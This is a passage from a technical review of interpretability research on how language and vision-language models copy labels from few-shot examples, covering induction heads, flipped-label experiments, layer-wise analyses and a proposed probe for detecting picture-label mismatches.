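Huang and colleagues switched these heads off and confirmed that the networks relied on them. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 19.9% without the previous-token head and to 6.2% without the induction head.

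They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had largely inherited them from the text-only model it was built on. On the dax-and-perpo task, where guessing gives 50%, switching off the five strongest induction heads lowered its accuracy from 74% to 58%. They report no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so part of the drop may be general damage to the model. Even before further training on this task, the model always answered with one of the labels in the prompt, so the training raised its accuracy only by making it better at choosing which label to copy.

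In an ordinary prompt, the token just before a label is usually a word or punctuation mark, such as the colon in "Answer:", so information about the picture has to reach the label by another route. The attention from labels to pictures that Wang and Li observed could be part of that route.

### What copying does with a wrong label

This circuit compares the query with each example's item but never compares an item with its own label. In the prompt from the first section, the examples are a beagle labelled "dog", a tabby labelled "dog" and a Siamese cat labelled "cat", and the query shows a black cat. Suppose an induction head gives each cat eight times as much attention as the beagle. "Dog" then receives 1 + 8 = 9 of the 17 parts of attention (53%), and "cat" receives 8 (47%). If the tabby were labelled correctly, "cat" would receive 94%.

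The calculation has the same form as the similarity-weighted vote that closely matched IDEFICS in classification. With more examples, the correct labels can therefore outweigh the wrong one. But a mislabelled cat image still counts as much as any other cat image equally similar to the query, even though a model that checked labels against images would give it no weight.

A label's position in the prompt can also matter. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that the copying heads favoured the last label over the first by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.3, but about two dozen other heads suppress the most recent label and roughly cancel this preference. Copying also depended on at least one label appearing more than once in the prompt, so a test with only one example of each label may underestimate how readily a model follows wrong labels.

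Huang and colleagues tested their small networks on wrong labels. They reassigned the labels of classes from training by a consistent rule and counted the reassigned label as correct. They report accuracy averaged over this test and one on new classes, so a score of 97.0% implies at least 94% with the reassigned labels. The labels in the training prompts were reliable, so treating a label as possibly wrong would never have helped the networks during training.

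Large models have also learned what label words mean, which can work against copying. Gao and Gao measured both influences in four sizes of Qwen3, using text prompts with 12 examples and labels such as "animal" and "food". They calculated a margin, the log-probability of the answer implied by the examples minus that of the other answer. If $R$ is the part of the margin that comes from the examples and $P$ the part that comes from the meaning of the words, the margin is $R + P$ with correct labels and $R - P$ with flipped ones.

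| Model size (weights) | Examples, $R$ | Word meaning, $P$ | Margin with flipped labels, $R - P$ | Odds of the flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 1.0 to 1 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 | 2.9 to 1 |

The influences of the examples and of word meaning cancel in the smallest model, but the examples have more influence in the largest, which may explain why larger models follow flipped labels more. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads at every size, but the influence of the examples grew faster than that of word meaning. A model could therefore resist flipped labels without detecting any mistake, because its knowledge of the words outweighs what it copies. The calculation doesn't rule out checking, however, since $R$ and $P$ can be worked out from the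 two margins of any model, including one that does check.

### Early and late layers after false examples

A model's developing answer can change from layer to layer. Halawi and colleagues tracked this in eleven text-only models by applying each model's final output step to the state in an earlier layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were labelled correctly or incorrectly. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, which in GPT-J happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After diverging, accuracy tended to rise with correctly labelled examples and fall with mislabelled ones.

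When the examples were false, removing the later layers of GPT-J raised its average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. With correct examples, accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing just the attention heads in those layers raised accuracy with false examples to 47.6%, so the loss of accuracy came mainly from what the model retrieved from earlier in the prompt. In GPT-NeoX, removing the later layers raised accuracy with false examples only from 45.2% to 46.1%.

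Halawi and colleagues traced part of the accuracy loss from wrong labels to what they call *false induction heads*, which attend to wrong labels on examples from the query's class and make those labels more likely as answers. They chose five such heads in GPT-J using a toy task with labels such as "sport" for vegetables. Switching these heads off reduced the accuracy gap between correctly and incorrectly labelled examples by an average of 38.9% across 14 other datasets, and accuracy fell little when the labels were correct. Switching off five random heads barely reduced the gap.

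They suggest that accuracy diverges where it does because only later layers encode whether each example is correct. If so, the model has the information it needs to check labels but copies the wrong ones anyway. But label copying could produce the same divergence without any such information. Before the copying heads act, the labels have little influence on the answer, so true and false examples give similar results. Once those heads act, the model copies the labels whether or not they are correct, so the results diverge.

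In a control experiment, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", and stopping the model at an early layer no longer gave better than random accuracy on movie reviews. They take this as evidence that the truth of the labels matters. The same doubt remains, though, because a model can learn what "A" stands for only from the prompt. The early layers may have done well with the real words just because the model had learned their meanings in training.

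Researchers could apply the same method to a multimodal model given pictures with flipped labels. It would show in which layer the labels begin to override the query's picture, but not whether the model had detected that the labels were wrong.

### Signs of a mismatch in text models

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, by Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), provides the closest evidence that a wrong label changes how a model represents an example. They studied text-only Llama 3 and Falcon models, which gather the meaning of an example's text at the token just before the label and then copy it into the label's state. Almost the same number of attention heads did this copying for correct and wrong labels, so the models didn't screen out mismatched examples at this step.

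Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether a review was positive or negative from the model's internal state at the token before the label, then applied it to the state at the label itself. The classifier did better there when the label was correct and worse when it was wrong. They think information from the review and the label adds together where the two overlap, so the word "positive" partly cancels the information that a review is negative.

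This could make a wrong label less harmful. The model would represent a negative review labelled "positive" as less negative, so the review would match a negative query less closely and the model would copy its label less. The effect would resemble partial checking, although nothing in the model would represent the label as wrong.

### An experiment to detect a contradiction

Wang and Li show that a model links a correct label to the relevant part of the example's picture, but they do not show that it detects a contradiction when the label is wrong. Hua and colleagues could detect a mismatch between a picture and its caption from a model's internal state, but the question they gave the model was about that same picture, whereas the question in a few-shot prompt is about a different picture from those in the examples.

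Drawn shapes would suit a test of this, because correct labels helped the largest Qwen3-VL model on such tasks and shuffled ones hurt it. Researchers could prepare four versions of a prompt that differ in a single example. Its picture shows a red or a green circle, and its label is "red" or "green". Two of the versions match and two do not. Let $h(\text{picture}, \text{label})$ be the internal state at the label in some layer. If the model simply adds information about the picture to information about the word, then

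$$h(\text{red}, \text{“red”}) + h(\text{green}, \text{“green”}) = h(\text{red}, \text{“green”}) + h(\text{green}, \text{“red”}).$$

If a model only adds its representations of the picture and the word, the matching and mismatched pairs of red and green have the same average state, so a linear probe, which scores a state by a weighted sum of its numbers, can't separate them. A probe that does separate them would show that the model has done more than add the two. Training the probe on some colours and testing it on others would show whether it detects mismatches in general or only particular combinations of red and green.

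Researchers would also have to show that the model uses the mismatch signal. They could remove the signal from the label's state and see whether the wrong label then has more influence on the answer. They could also add it to a correctly labelled example, and the model should then answer about as it would if that example were missing from the prompt. Gao and Gao's experiments suggest two controls, which should both have little effect: making a random change of the same size, and replacing the picture with another of the same colour.

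The researchers should repeat the test at the last token of the prompt. In models such as Qwen3-VL, that token can attend to both the example's picture and its label, so the model might compare them only when it answers the query. If the probe finds a mismatch signal at either position but removing the signal doesn't change the answers, the model encodes the mismatch without using it to answer.
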